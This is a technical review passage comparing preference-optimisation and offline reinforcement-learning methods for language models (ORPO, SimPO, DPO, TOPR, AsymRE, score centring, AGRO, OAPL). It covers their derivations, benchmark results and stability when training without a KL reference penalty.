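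Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from a problem with supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a small model on preferred answers alone, the rejected answers became more likely too, because the two kinds of answer have much in common. ORPO adds a term that separates them:

−log p(y_w) − λ log σ( log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l) )

Here p(y) is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and odds(y) = p(y)/(1 − p(y)). The first term is the ordinary supervised loss, and λ weights the second. One run replaces both the supervised and preference stages, so there is no earlier model to use as a reference.

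The supervised term makes ORPO sensitive to the absolute probability of the preferred answer. For the pair in the table, ORPO's loss at λ = 0.1 rises from 0.98 to 1.03, so training with it would discourage the change that SimPO encourages. At λ = 1 the loss falls from 1.68 to 1.29, so ORPO would favour the change too. Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Preferred answers became more likely at λ = 0.1, while at λ = 1 both preferred and rejected answers became less likely as the gap between them widened.

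The method uses odds rather than a plain ratio of probabilities because the probability ratio suppresses rejected answers too strongly while the model is still learning the task. With identical settings, the probability ratio quickly drove the rejected answers' average log-probability below −4, whereas the odds version reached that level only after overfitting had begun.

### Benchmark results in 2024 and since

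In 2024, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO in all four of their main settings. They trained the "supervised" models, which had previously had only supervised fine-tuning, on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For the "instruct" models, they sampled five new answers per prompt from the starting model and paired the best with the worst, as scored by a reward model. The figures are win rates in percent, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2. Arena-Hard has 500 harder, mostly technical requests.

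| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO also took about 20% less training time and about 10% less peak memory than DPO, although DPO can save the same memory by computing the reference model's scores for the fixed answers before training.

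These gains may not have come from dropping the reference. When the team added length normalisation to DPO and kept the reference, the supervised Mistral model rose from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO, but the instruct model fell from 26.8% to 21.7%. Preferred and rejected answers differed in length much more in the supervised model's dataset than in the instruct model's, so some of SimPO's advantage probably came from correcting a length bias in the data.

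Later comparisons mostly show a smaller advantage or none. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tuned both methods on two model families. Starting from supervised models, SimPO won on AlpacaEval 2 by 13.1% to 10.5% with Llama 3.2 3B and by 34.7% to 24.8% with Qwen2.5 7B. Starting from instruct models, with newly sampled answers, it lost by 33.8% to 36.3% with Llama and by 51.7% to 52.2% with Qwen. They also suggest that the smaller length differences in the new data explain the reversal.

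The most careful comparison is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight methods from the same supervised starting models and searched at least six values of β for each, usually with several learning rates. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO scored 21.5%, ORPO 20.9%, IPO 19.1% and DPO 19.0%, with uncertainty of about two points either way. On summarisation with a 3-billion-parameter model, all four won between 90% and 92% of comparisons. Including a reference in the loss made no consistent difference on these tasks or on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Results depended more on whether the loss compared the two answers with each other, as these four do, or scored each answer separately.

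*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for SimPO and worse ones for ORPO. On Llama 3.2 3B, SimPO averaged 6.62 and DPO 6.45, while on SmolLM 3B DPO was slightly ahead, by 4.70 to 4.59. ORPO training lowered the Llama model's average from 6.33 to 2.12, with declines in all eight categories. ORPO matched DPO on SmolLM, so the drop on Llama may reflect a bad setting for that model more than a flaw in the loss.

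The controlled comparisons don't show that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO, although the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that it does and recommends SimPO as the default for most developers. SimPO remains a reasonable choice when memory is limited or answer lengths vary widely.

### Deriving SimPO from an entropy bonus

DPO follows from a KL-penalised objective, whereas Meng and colleagues motivated SimPO by intuition and experiment. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply a derivation by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy:

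J(π) = E[r(y)] + αH(π), with H(π) = −E[log π(y)]

This amounts to a KL penalty towards a reference that gives all N possible answers the same probability, because KL(π‖uniform) = log N − H(π). The steps of the DPO derivation then carry over with the reference probabilities constant:

π*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z

r(y) = α log π*(y) + α log Z

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( α log π*(y_w) − α log π*(y_l) )

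Z cancels as before, and so do the reference probabilities, which leaves the core of SimPO. The margin and the division by length do not follow from this objective. Çağatan and Akgün describe both as practical additions.

The division does nearly follow if the entropy bonus is itself divided by length. Maximising E[r(y) − (α/|y|) log π(y)] gives an optimum at which

r(y) = (α/|y|) (log π(y) + 1) + constant

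The difference between two rewards is then SimPO's difference plus α/|y_w| − α/|y_l|, and this added term is only −0.02 for the pair in the table. The margin still does not follow from the derivation.

SimPO's objective does not explain why the method works, because its optimal policy can be very bad. Of the roughly 10⁵¹¹ possible 100-token answers mentioned earlier, suppose 10²⁰⁰ make sense and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. At α = 0.1, each sensible answer is 22,000 times as likely as each senseless one, but there are so many senseless answers that together they take practically all the probability. A sensible reference model would have ruled them out. SimPO's good results therefore depend on training stopping far from this optimum.

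### The entropy bonus in online training

If SimPO is the offline form of an entropy bonus, the same bonus might replace the KL penalty online. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts from TL;DR. They used RLOO, a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the prompt. The two kinds of run maximised

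KL penalty: r(y) − 0.05 log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Entropy bonus: r(y) − (β/|y|) log π(y)

with six values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries from the dataset.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimised | Over-optimised | Over-optimised |
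| Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Over-optimised | Stable |
| Entropy bonus, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Not run | Over-optimised | Not run |

For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the full sweep covered only the two lower learning rates, because higher ones had consistently led to rapid over-optimisation. Even at these lower rates, no entropy coefficient produced a policy better than the supervised starting model.

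The stable runs provide no evidence that the entropy bonus helped. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on its starting point, but it did about as well with the entropy coefficient set to zero. The bonus shrank during stable runs and grew during over-optimised ones, which suggests that rising entropy accompanies the failure instead of preventing it.

The difference between the two formulas may explain this. The KL term pulls a drifting policy back towards the reference. The entropy term always gives a higher reward to less likely text, however strange, so nothing pulls the policy back towards sensible language. In the entropy runs, the KL between successive policies kept growing, and tightening the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not stop this in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

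Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that the reward favoured low entropy. At 10⁻⁶ this kept the 1-billion model stable with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.05 the win rate came close to the KL penalty's. This is better evidence than the correlation, because only the sign of the term changed. For the 2.8-billion model, however, small coefficients stalled learning and large ones led to over-optimisation again.

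These experiments cover only one task and one model family, with a single random seed per setting, so chance could explain why the middle-sized model did worst. The entropy and KL terms also differed in strength. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so for a full-length summary even the largest entropy coefficient weighted the log-probability by only 0.5/53, or about 0.009, against 0.05 in the KL runs. A stronger entropy bonus seems unlikely to have helped, given its direction, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of reference from that of the term's strength.

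### What may replace the reference offline

SimPO avoids these failures offline often enough to be useful. Meng and colleagues attribute this to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of large models. They found a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model, but they measured it on preferred answers from a held-out set, so this measurement would not detect drift towards answers unlike any in the data. They also warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates.

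The learning rate has the best experimental support. In an offline test with Pythia 1B on TL;DR, Çağatan and Akgün found that SimPO over-optimised at 10⁻⁶ with every margin they tried, although that rate is known to work for DPO. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ SimPO trained well. Meng and colleagues varied only the learning rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saw a trade-off between conversation and other skills (all figures in percent):

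| | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K, mathematics | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At 10⁻⁶, Gemma 2 9B kept its GSM8K score of 87.4% and lost only 1.2 points on MMLU, so the safe range depends on the model.

Çağatan and Akgün propose that the margin partly replaces the reference model, because the reference's contribution to each pair stayed within a narrow range during a DPO run and a constant could approximate it. This similarity doesn't test stability. Their own experiment also counts against the idea, since larger margins made over-optimisation worse at the higher learning rate. Setting the margin, γ, to zero lowered SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.5% to 16.8% for the supervised Mistral model and from 32.1%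 to 30.9% for the instruct one, but both still beat DPO. The margin improves quality when its size is right. The survey describes it as regularisation, which is hard to reconcile with a term that pushes answers further apart.

The evidence for length normalisation is stronger. Removing it produced long, repetitive text and cut the same two scores to 11.9% and 19.1%. This isolates its effect on quality and on one form of degeneration, but not on drift in general.

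A fixed dataset may itself help stabilise training, but this is still a conjecture. The online experiments changed both the source of the answers and the loss, so they can't separate the two effects. A fixed dataset is not enough on its own, because SimPO over-optimised on one at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

The evidence for few passes as a safeguard is also weak. Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three passes in preliminary runs and found that one generally worked best, both with and without a reference model. Hong and colleagues trained ORPO for up to ten passes and, for most models, kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, which is a different safeguard.

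Two experiments isolated the supervised term, and both showed that it has a drawback. Gorbatovski and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on supervised data, then applied ORPO with and without its supervised term. The model scored 13.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with the term and 24.1% without it, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Running ORPO in a single stage, as its designers intended, gave 14.8%. The supervised data helped, but it worked better as a separate stage.

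Adding a supervised term to SimPO had mixed effects. In a Llama 3 run by Meng and colleagues, it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4% but raised GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering much of what SimPO had lost. *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) added one because SimPO alone sometimes made the model stray from its instructions. The term seems to preserve some existing skills. None of these experiments tests whether it prevents collapse, but ORPO includes such a term and still failed on Llama 3.2 3B, so the term isn't always enough to prevent it.

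### Whether SimPO is less robust

Pan and colleagues argue in *Pre-DPO* that, without a reference model, SimPO is less robust and needs stricter conditions to avoid forgetting. They cite Meng and colleagues, who listed conditions for success and warned that SimPO could fail, but saw no collapse in well-tuned runs. Pan and colleagues did not test robustness or forgetting themselves.

Pan and colleagues tested another use of the reference. They first trained a model with DPO or SimPO, then returned to the starting model and trained it with DPO, using the first trained model as the reference. When the first round used SimPO, the second raised AlpacaEval 2 scores in all four settings, for example from 13.1% to 18.1% for the supervised Llama model. The reference here gives more weight to pairs that the first round learned well, and no longer holds the policy near its starting point. The gain shows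 that a reference can be useful, but not that SimPO is unstable without one. Pan and colleagues compared the method with two passes of DPO, which use the same amount of computation, but not with two passes of SimPO.

Other work supports the claim better. SimPO failed at a learning rate that suits DPO, which is direct evidence, though from only one small model and one task. Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of supervised training before the preference stage. With 1% to 5% of the data (about 2,000 to 10,000 examples), DPO and IPO did better than the reference-free methods. With about 10% or more, every method reached at least 95% of its full score.

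On forgetting, the evidence is mixed. Meng and colleagues measured GSM8K accuracy before and after training, with worked examples in the prompt:

| | Before | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

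SimPO's scores dropped clearly more than DPO's in two settings and about the same in the other two. DPO's largest drop was 19 points, even though the reference model was in its loss function throughout. The reference may make DPO more tolerant of a high learning rate or a weak starting model, but it does not reliably prevent forgetting.

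## Offline reinforcement learning on scored answers without a KL term

Preference losses always compare one answer with another. When each stored answer has its own score, such as +1 if a program accepts it and −1 if not, the simplest approach is to apply REINFORCE as if the policy had just generated the answers. This is unstable because nothing limits how strongly it lowers the probability of a bad answer. A KL term can limit this. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) does so without a KL term, by reducing the weight of a bad answer as the policy becomes less likely to give it.

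### Why naive REINFORCE fails on old data

With rewards of +1 and −1, naive REINFORCE on stored answers maximises

Σ_good μ(y) log π(y) − Σ_bad μ(y) log π(y)

The sum over good answers can't exceed zero, because a log-probability is never positive, while the sum over bad answers has no upper limit. Suppose the sampling policy μ has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability 0.5, and training starts from μ.

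| π(bad) | Bad answer's term, 0.5 × (−ln π) | Truncated importance ratio | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.000001 | 6.9 | 0.000002 | 1.00 |

Lowering π(bad) from 0.01 to 0.000001 improves the true reward by only 0.02 but triples the bad answer's term. The bad answer still makes up half of every batch.

The update to the logits shows why the pressure never lets up. If every answer had its own logit, a training step would change the logit of answer y in proportion to

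μ(y) R(y) − π(y) R̄

where R̄ is the average reward in the dataset. As the policy abandons a bad answer, π(y) goes to zero and the second term vanishes, but the first stays at −μ(y). The second term also affects answers that are not in the data at all. If R̄ is negative, their logits rise, whether they are sensible or not.

A real network has no separate logit for each answer, because good and bad answers share most of their tokens. This sometimes lets training settle. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, derive where. Let m₊ be the share of good answers that use a certain token at a certain point, m₋ the share of bad answers that do, and ρ the total weight of the bad answers relative to the good ones. If ρ is below 1, the token's probability settles at

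m₊ + (ρ/(1 − ρ)) × (m₊ − m₋)

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. When a third of the answers are bad, ρ is 0.5. A token that appears in 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones then settles at 80%. But for a token that appears in 70% and 30%, the formula gives 110%, so its probability heads towards 1 and its logit grows without end. A minority of bad answers can therefore be enough to destabilise training. When ρ is 1 or more, there is no stable resting point, except in trivial cases.

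### How TOPR limits the push

Weighting each answer by its importance ratio, π(y)/μ(y), works well for bad answers, because their weight shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to produce them. But it can be unhelpful for good answers. If the policy is a hundred times less likely than μ to produce a correct solution, that solution gets only 1% of its normal weight, even though the policy has most to learn from such answers.

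Le Roux and colleagues therefore treat the two groups differently:

∇J_TOPR = Σ_good μ(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) + Σ_bad μ(y) min(π(y)/μ(y), 1) R(y) ∇log π(y)

Good answers keep their full weight, as in supervised fine-tuning. Bad answers are weighted by the importance ratio, capped at 1 so that a few extreme ratios can't dominate a batch.

Integrating the gradient shows why the TOPR objective is bounded. With a reward of −1, a bad answer contributes −π(y) as long as π(y) is no higher than μ(y), and training can raise this to at most zero. A good answer contributes μ(y)(1 + log(π(y)/μ(y))), which is highest when π(y) = 1. In the two-answer example, the objective rises from 0 to 0.83 to 0.85 down the rows of the table, and its ceiling is also about 0.85. The objective is bounded only if the weight on bad answers can fall to zero. With a minimum weight of 0.01, the runaway term would still grow, but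 a hundred times more slowly.

The fading can be fast because the ratio applies to the whole answer. If the policy's log-probability for a 300-token solution falls by an average of 0.01 per token, the ratio drops to about 0.05. The fading slows the decline in the answer's probability but doesn't stop it. In the simplified setting where each answer has its own logit, Huo and colleagues show that the probability of a repeatedly penalised answer falls exponentially with the number of updates under the naive rule, and roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates under TOPR.

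In that same setting, TOPR would eventually reach a policy that gives bad answers probability zero and good answers probability in proportion to μ(y)R(y). Supervised fine-tuning on the good answers alone has the same optimum, so if bad answers help, they must do so by changing how a real network generalises from limited data. The policy TOPR reaches also doesn't fully maximise a graded reward. If two equally common answers earn 1 and 2, it gives them probabilities of one third and two thirds, for an average reward of 1.67 instead of 2.

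The part of TOPR's objective for good answers is effectively a forward KL, because raising their log-probabilities moves π towards the reward-weighted version of μ. That distribution gives TOPR a fixed target, even though it has no reference model and no β.

### The alternatives compared

Several other methods differ from TOPR only in the weight that multiplies R(y)∇log π(y). PPO is shown with its usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

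| | Weight on a good answer | Weight on a bad answer | Result on old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | Stable, but learns nothing from bad answers |
| Naive REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | No upper limit on the objective |
| Full importance sampling | π/μ | π/μ | Correct on average, but very noisy |
| Truncated importance sampling | π/μ, at most 1 | π/μ, at most 1 | Stable, but slow to learn unlikely good answers |
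| PPO clipping | π/μ, or 0 above 1.2 | π/μ, or 0 below 0.8 | Stops learning close to μ |
| TOPR | 1 | π/μ, at most 1 | Bounded objective and fast learning from good answers |

PPO's clipping suits online training, where new answers soon arrive, but on a fixed dataset it discards most of the learning signal. When the ratio is computed over a whole answer of 300 tokens, a good answer stops contributing to the gradient once its log-probability has risen by an average of 0.0006 per token.

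### The baseline as a hidden KL term

In online training, subtracting a baseline c from every reward reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged. On old data, it changes what the policy learns. The baseline adds −c·E_μ[log π(y)] to the naive objective, which equals c·KL(μ‖π) plus a constant. A negative baseline therefore penalises the policy for moving away from μ, and a positive one rewards it for doing so. The effect is absent online because π and μ are equal there, which makes the gradient of KL(μ‖π) zero.

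A sufficiently negative baseline c can make naive REINFORCE stable, but guaranteeing stability requires c to be as low as the lowest reward. If the rewards are +1 and −1, then c = −1, and subtracting it gives rewards of 2 and 0. The bad answers then contribute nothing to the gradient, so the method becomes supervised fine-tuning on the good answers.

Another way to describe the baseline is by the balance of good and bad answers that it creates. If a share p of the answers is good, the good ones have weight 1 − c and the bad ones 1 + c, so the effective share of good answers is

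p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

In a dataset where half the answers are good, a baseline of 0.7 lowers the effective share of good answers to 15%. If only 10% are good, a baseline of −0.8 raises the effective share to 50%. The average reward, which is the most common baseline, gives 50% for any dataset. In the analysis by Huo and colleagues, this corresponds to ρ = 1, where naive training on fixed data already has no stable equilibrium.

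Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), proposed by Arnal and colleagues in 2025, responds by setting the baseline somewhat below the average. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that this is the same as adding a term that makes the policy imitate the older policy's answers. The gains look real but uneven. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports one comparison on off-policy data in which AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics tests and GRPO 46.4%. AsymRE was ahead by 9 points on MATH500 and 5.4 on GSM8K, but behind by 1.1 to 4.5 points on problems from the 2023 AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

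### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR with Llama 3 8B. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and 32 to each of the 7,500 in MATH. Correct solutions received a reward of +1 and all others −1, with no baseline. The researchers then trained the model once on its own solutions, without a KL penalty.

On GSM8K, naive REINFORCE improved accuracy at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its output lacked the phrase that the grader needed to find the answer. Only about a third of the training solutions were bad, which suggests that collapse can occur even when most answers are good. PPO made little progress. DPO, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, did well but finished far below TOPR. Of the four methods, only TOPR substantially reduced invalid output. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's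 accuracy.

Training on the correct solutions alone was also stable, but produced a much less accurate model. Since the two methods have the same theoretical optimum, this is good evidence that training on incorrect solutions as well helps a real network generalise. The incorrect solutions were particularly useful for problems the model had rarely or never solved.

To find the best balance of correct and incorrect solutions, the team built two datasets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10% correct and the other with 50%, and varied the baseline. On both, TOPR did best when the effective share of correct solutions was about 10% to 20%, and accuracy dropped markedly above 50%. A test on MATH gave the same range. Selecting solutions to reach a given share worked slightly better than adjusting the baseline.

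This is the opposite of AsymRE's advice, since a share below 50% requires a baseline above the average reward. The two are compatible because AsymRE has no taper, so the good answers must outweigh the bad ones. TOPR can tolerate many more bad answers because it tapers their weight.

Le Roux and colleagues suggest that a low share of correct solutions helps by shifting weight to hard problems. Suppose an easy problem has 15 correct solutions out of 16 and a hard one has only 1. With a baseline of −1, only correct solutions count, so the easy problem gets 15 times the total weight of the hard one. With a baseline of 0.8, the hard problem gets almost six times the weight of the easy one. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation between these weights and accuracy.

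The same idea worked when they repeated sampling and training. They drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the dataset with incorrect ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The method was less effective on MATH in the early rounds, when correct solutions were scarce.

TOPR has also been used to train an 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter model. The judge's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%.

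Under the default settings, full importance sampling performed as well as TOPR. Its gradients grew steadily, but the software clipped every gradient to a maximum norm of 1, which hid the problem. For a stress test, the team raised that limit to 100 and used a dataset with 60% incorrect solutions. TOPR did worse than before but still improved on the starting model. Full importance sampling made the model worse, raising its share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%. Truncation therefore adds a safety margin, but in ordinary conditions gradient clipping provided much of the same protection. Clipping at the default limit did not, however, stop naive REINFORCE from collapsing.

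### How far the TOPR results reach

These experiments show that offline training on scored answers can be stable without a KL penalty. No run included a penalty, so the experiments don't show that training is better without one, and they don't test Le Roux and colleagues' view that a penalty would stabilise training but slow it down.

The training setup also gave the policy limited opportunity to move far from μ. The data always came from the model at the start of the round, training made one pass over it before new data arrived, and the learning rate was only 5 × 10⁻⁷.

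Data from another model would be a harder test, and Le Roux and colleagues expect it to cause numerical problems. If the policy's average log-probability per token for another model's answers is 0.1 lower than that model's own, the ratio for a 300-token answer starts at about 10⁻¹³. This suggests that the bad answers would have practically no weight from the first step, and that TOPR would turn into supervised fine-tuning on the good ones. Training would be stable but would lose the advantage seen in the experiments.

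Huo and colleagues later tested conditions closer to these. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy trained on a fixed set of answers from a separate generator. Their own method, DRPO, also gradually reduces the weight on bad answers towards zero, but the weight depends only on how unlikely an answer has become under the current policy, so DRPO doesn't need μ. The developer chooses how unlikely an answer must be before the reduction starts.

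| | AsymRE | TOPR variant | DPO | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 6.8% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Solved in at least one of 8 attempts | 14.4% | 14.4% | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| Valid expressions | 99.5% | 99.1% | 66.2% | 99.4% |

The three methods without a reference model in the loss all stayed stable. DPO, whose loss contained a frozen reference, did not preserve the performance of its starting checkpoint, and a third of its expressions were invalid. In a related sweep, a model trained only on good answers solved 14.0% of puzzles within eight attempts. This is close to TOPR's result and would fit the prediction that TOPR behaves much like supervised fine-tuning on outside data. However, the evidence is limited because the model was small, the scores were low, and the TOPR version estimated its own μ, so Huo and colleagues say that it is not a faithful reproduction.

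They also tested the mechanism in an artificial task with continuous actions. Removing the bad examples that the policy had already moved far away from prevented collapse, while removing only the nearby ones made little difference. A moderate amount of negative feedback raised performance above what good examples alone could achieve. This supports the reasoning behind TOPR's taper, although continuous actions exaggerate the problem because a bad example pushes the policy harder the farther away it is.

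In the same analysis, a reference penalty restores a stable equilibrium in a simplified linear model when bad examples outweigh good ones, but only if the penalty's strength exceeds the difference between their weights. With 60% of examples scored −1 and 40% scored +1, it would have to exceed 0.2. A penalty is therefore one way to fix this instability, but it has to be tuned to the dataset, whereas a taper works without such tuning in the same model.

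### Score centring on a fixed dataset

Another recent correction, score centring, removes the hidden KL term instead of adjusting it. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, split each token's update into a part that depends on which tokens lead to reward and a "drift" towards or away from μ, then subtract the drift. This drift is the same effect that the baseline produces, measured at each token.

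They designed the method for online training, where μ is a slightly inaccurate copy of the policy. A pull towards μ is dangerous in that setting because μ moves with the policy and the error compounds. The same pull is harmless offline because μ is fixed. In their preliminary experiment with Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, offline training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. In online training with a mismatched sampler, those rewards were the least stable of the three kinds they tried.

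Score centring probably wouldn't rescue offline training with negative rewards. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, prove that it is equivalent to computing the update with the sampler's logits in place of the policy's. If q(v) is the sampler's probability for token v and A the answer's reward after subtracting the baseline, the logit of v changes in proportion to

A × (1 − q(v)) if v is the stored token, and −A × q(v) otherwise

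The update doesn't depend on the policy's own probabilities. On a fixed dataset q never changes either, so each pass pushes the logits by the same amount, however far they have already moved. Score centring can also fail online. Aghajohari and colleagues used it to train a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K, with a sampler that stored its attention cache at only 4 bits of precision. The model learned at first and then quickly collapsed, with or without truncated importance sampling.

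### Keeping the penalty in offline training

A KL term can stop the runaway push in a different way, by giving each stored answer a finite target. Tang and colleagues start from the solution to the penalised objective. Under the best policy, the penalised reward

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

has the same value for every answer to a prompt. AGRO therefore minimises the variance of this quantity over the stored answers. No importance ratio is necessary, because the condition holds for each answer regardless of how often μ produced it.

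In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the penalised rewards start at 0, 1 and 2. At the optimum for β = 1, all three are 0.77. If training overshoots and makes the first answer a thousand times less likely than it is under the reference, its penalised reward rises to 6.9. This is above average, so the next update makes the answer more likely again. With β = 0, there is no such correction, and the update is naive REINFORCE with the average reward as its baseline.

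AGRO needs at least two answers per prompt to compute a variance. For datasets with only one, Tang and colleagues describe an approach by Richemond and colleagues (2024), who train a second function, V(x), to predict the common value for each prompt:

(r(y) − V(x) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))²

This makes it possible to learn from single ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while keeping the penalty.

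Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give a more general argument for the KL term. They consider updates that combine a weight for each answer, a baseline and possibly a KL penalty, and ask when the average update is zero at the best policy. Without a penalty, the weights at that policy must be proportional to the whole-answer importance ratios, at least for answers whose reward differs from the baseline. Adding a penalty allows the weights to all be 1 if the baseline is the average penalised reward.

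TOPR passes this test when all good answers earn the same reward. At its optimum, the good answers have equal importance ratios and the bad ones have a ratio of zero, which matches TOPR's weights up to a constant. It fails when rewards are graded, as the example with rewards of 1 and 2 shows. So the theorem is a weaker objection to TOPR on right-or-wrong tasks than it might appear.

The penalised version doesn't prevent the stored answers from losing probability. If the policy makes every stored answer ten times less likely, all the penalised rewards rise equally and their variance doesn't change. The lost probability can go to any other answers, as in DPO. Cao and colleagues therefore need the data to cover every policy that training might return. Lowering the baseline slightly, as AsymRE does, adds an imitation term that keeps probability on the stored answers, so the data only has to cover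 the policy one hopes to match. Their theorem requires a shift of only about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight answers each.

That guarantee also assumes that the set of available policies is closed under a certain kind of mixing. Like the KL result, it assumes that each action has a predictable outcome, which is true for plain text but often not for agents that use tools.

The most practical evidence for a KL term on old data comes from Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. Their method, OAPL, fits the same kind of regression but measures the KL from the sampling policy μ and has no penalty towards the original model. For each prompt they estimate the common value from a group of G answers as

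V̂ = β₁ log( (1/G) Σ exp(r(y)/β₁) )

and then minimise (β₂ log(π(y)/μ(y)) − (r(y) − V̂))². With β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0.01 and half the answers correct, the targets are to raise the log-probability of a correct answer by 38 and to lower that of an incorrect one by 62. These are large shifts, but for a 10,000-token solution they come to less than 0.01 per token, and training has no reason to go further.

Ritter and colleagues applied OAPL to a 14-billion-parameter programming model in two offline rounds. The first made one pass over a fixed dataset, or about 400 updates, and the second made four passes over new answers to 4,000 prompts. The resulting model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting model with a version of GRPO, and used about 200,000 generated answers instead of 650,000. However, they chose the best of four checkpoints on the test itself, which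 slightly inflates their score, and they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published result. They also didn't compare OAPL with TOPR or with a version lacking the KL term. The experiment therefore shows that regression with a KL term works on quite old data, including over several passes, but not that the term was necessary.

Zhang develops the same approach in KLPO and makes its relation to score centring explicit. Both methods use the same centred update. Score centring multiplies it by the reward, while KLPO first subtracts β times the log-ratio between policy and sampler from the reward. Score centring would need this subtracted term to reach a resting point on fixed data.

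### How much data the penalty saves

In theory a penalty can also reduce the amount of data that offline training needs. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that in the worst case any method needs a number of stored steps of at least the order of

K C H³ / (ε × max{ε, β})

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best penalised policy, K is the number of possible situation-action pairs, H is the effective number of steps in a task, and C is a measure of how poorly the data covers the best policy. For ε = 0.01, raising β from 0.01 or less to 0.1 cuts the requirement by a factor of ten, if everything else stays the same. Ji and colleagues, whom Liu cites, had earlier established the corresponding rate for single-step tasks.

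Part of the reduction comes from an easier goal, since ε is the distance from the best penalised policy rather than from the highest possible reward. The penalty also keeps that policy close enough to the reference model for the reference's data to cover it, because it limits the factor by which the policy can raise any answer's probability. With rewards from 0 to 1, this limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 it is e^1000, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

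Liu's bounds are too far from practice to settle whether language models need the penalty. They treat every situation and action as separate, so K would be extremely large for text. Liu's method is also known to match the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, only when β is at least 1.4H or the data already covers the relevant actions well. A β of 1.4H exceeds the highest total reward, and with a penalty that strong, the best policy in a task with predictable outcomes could at most roughly double an answer's probability.

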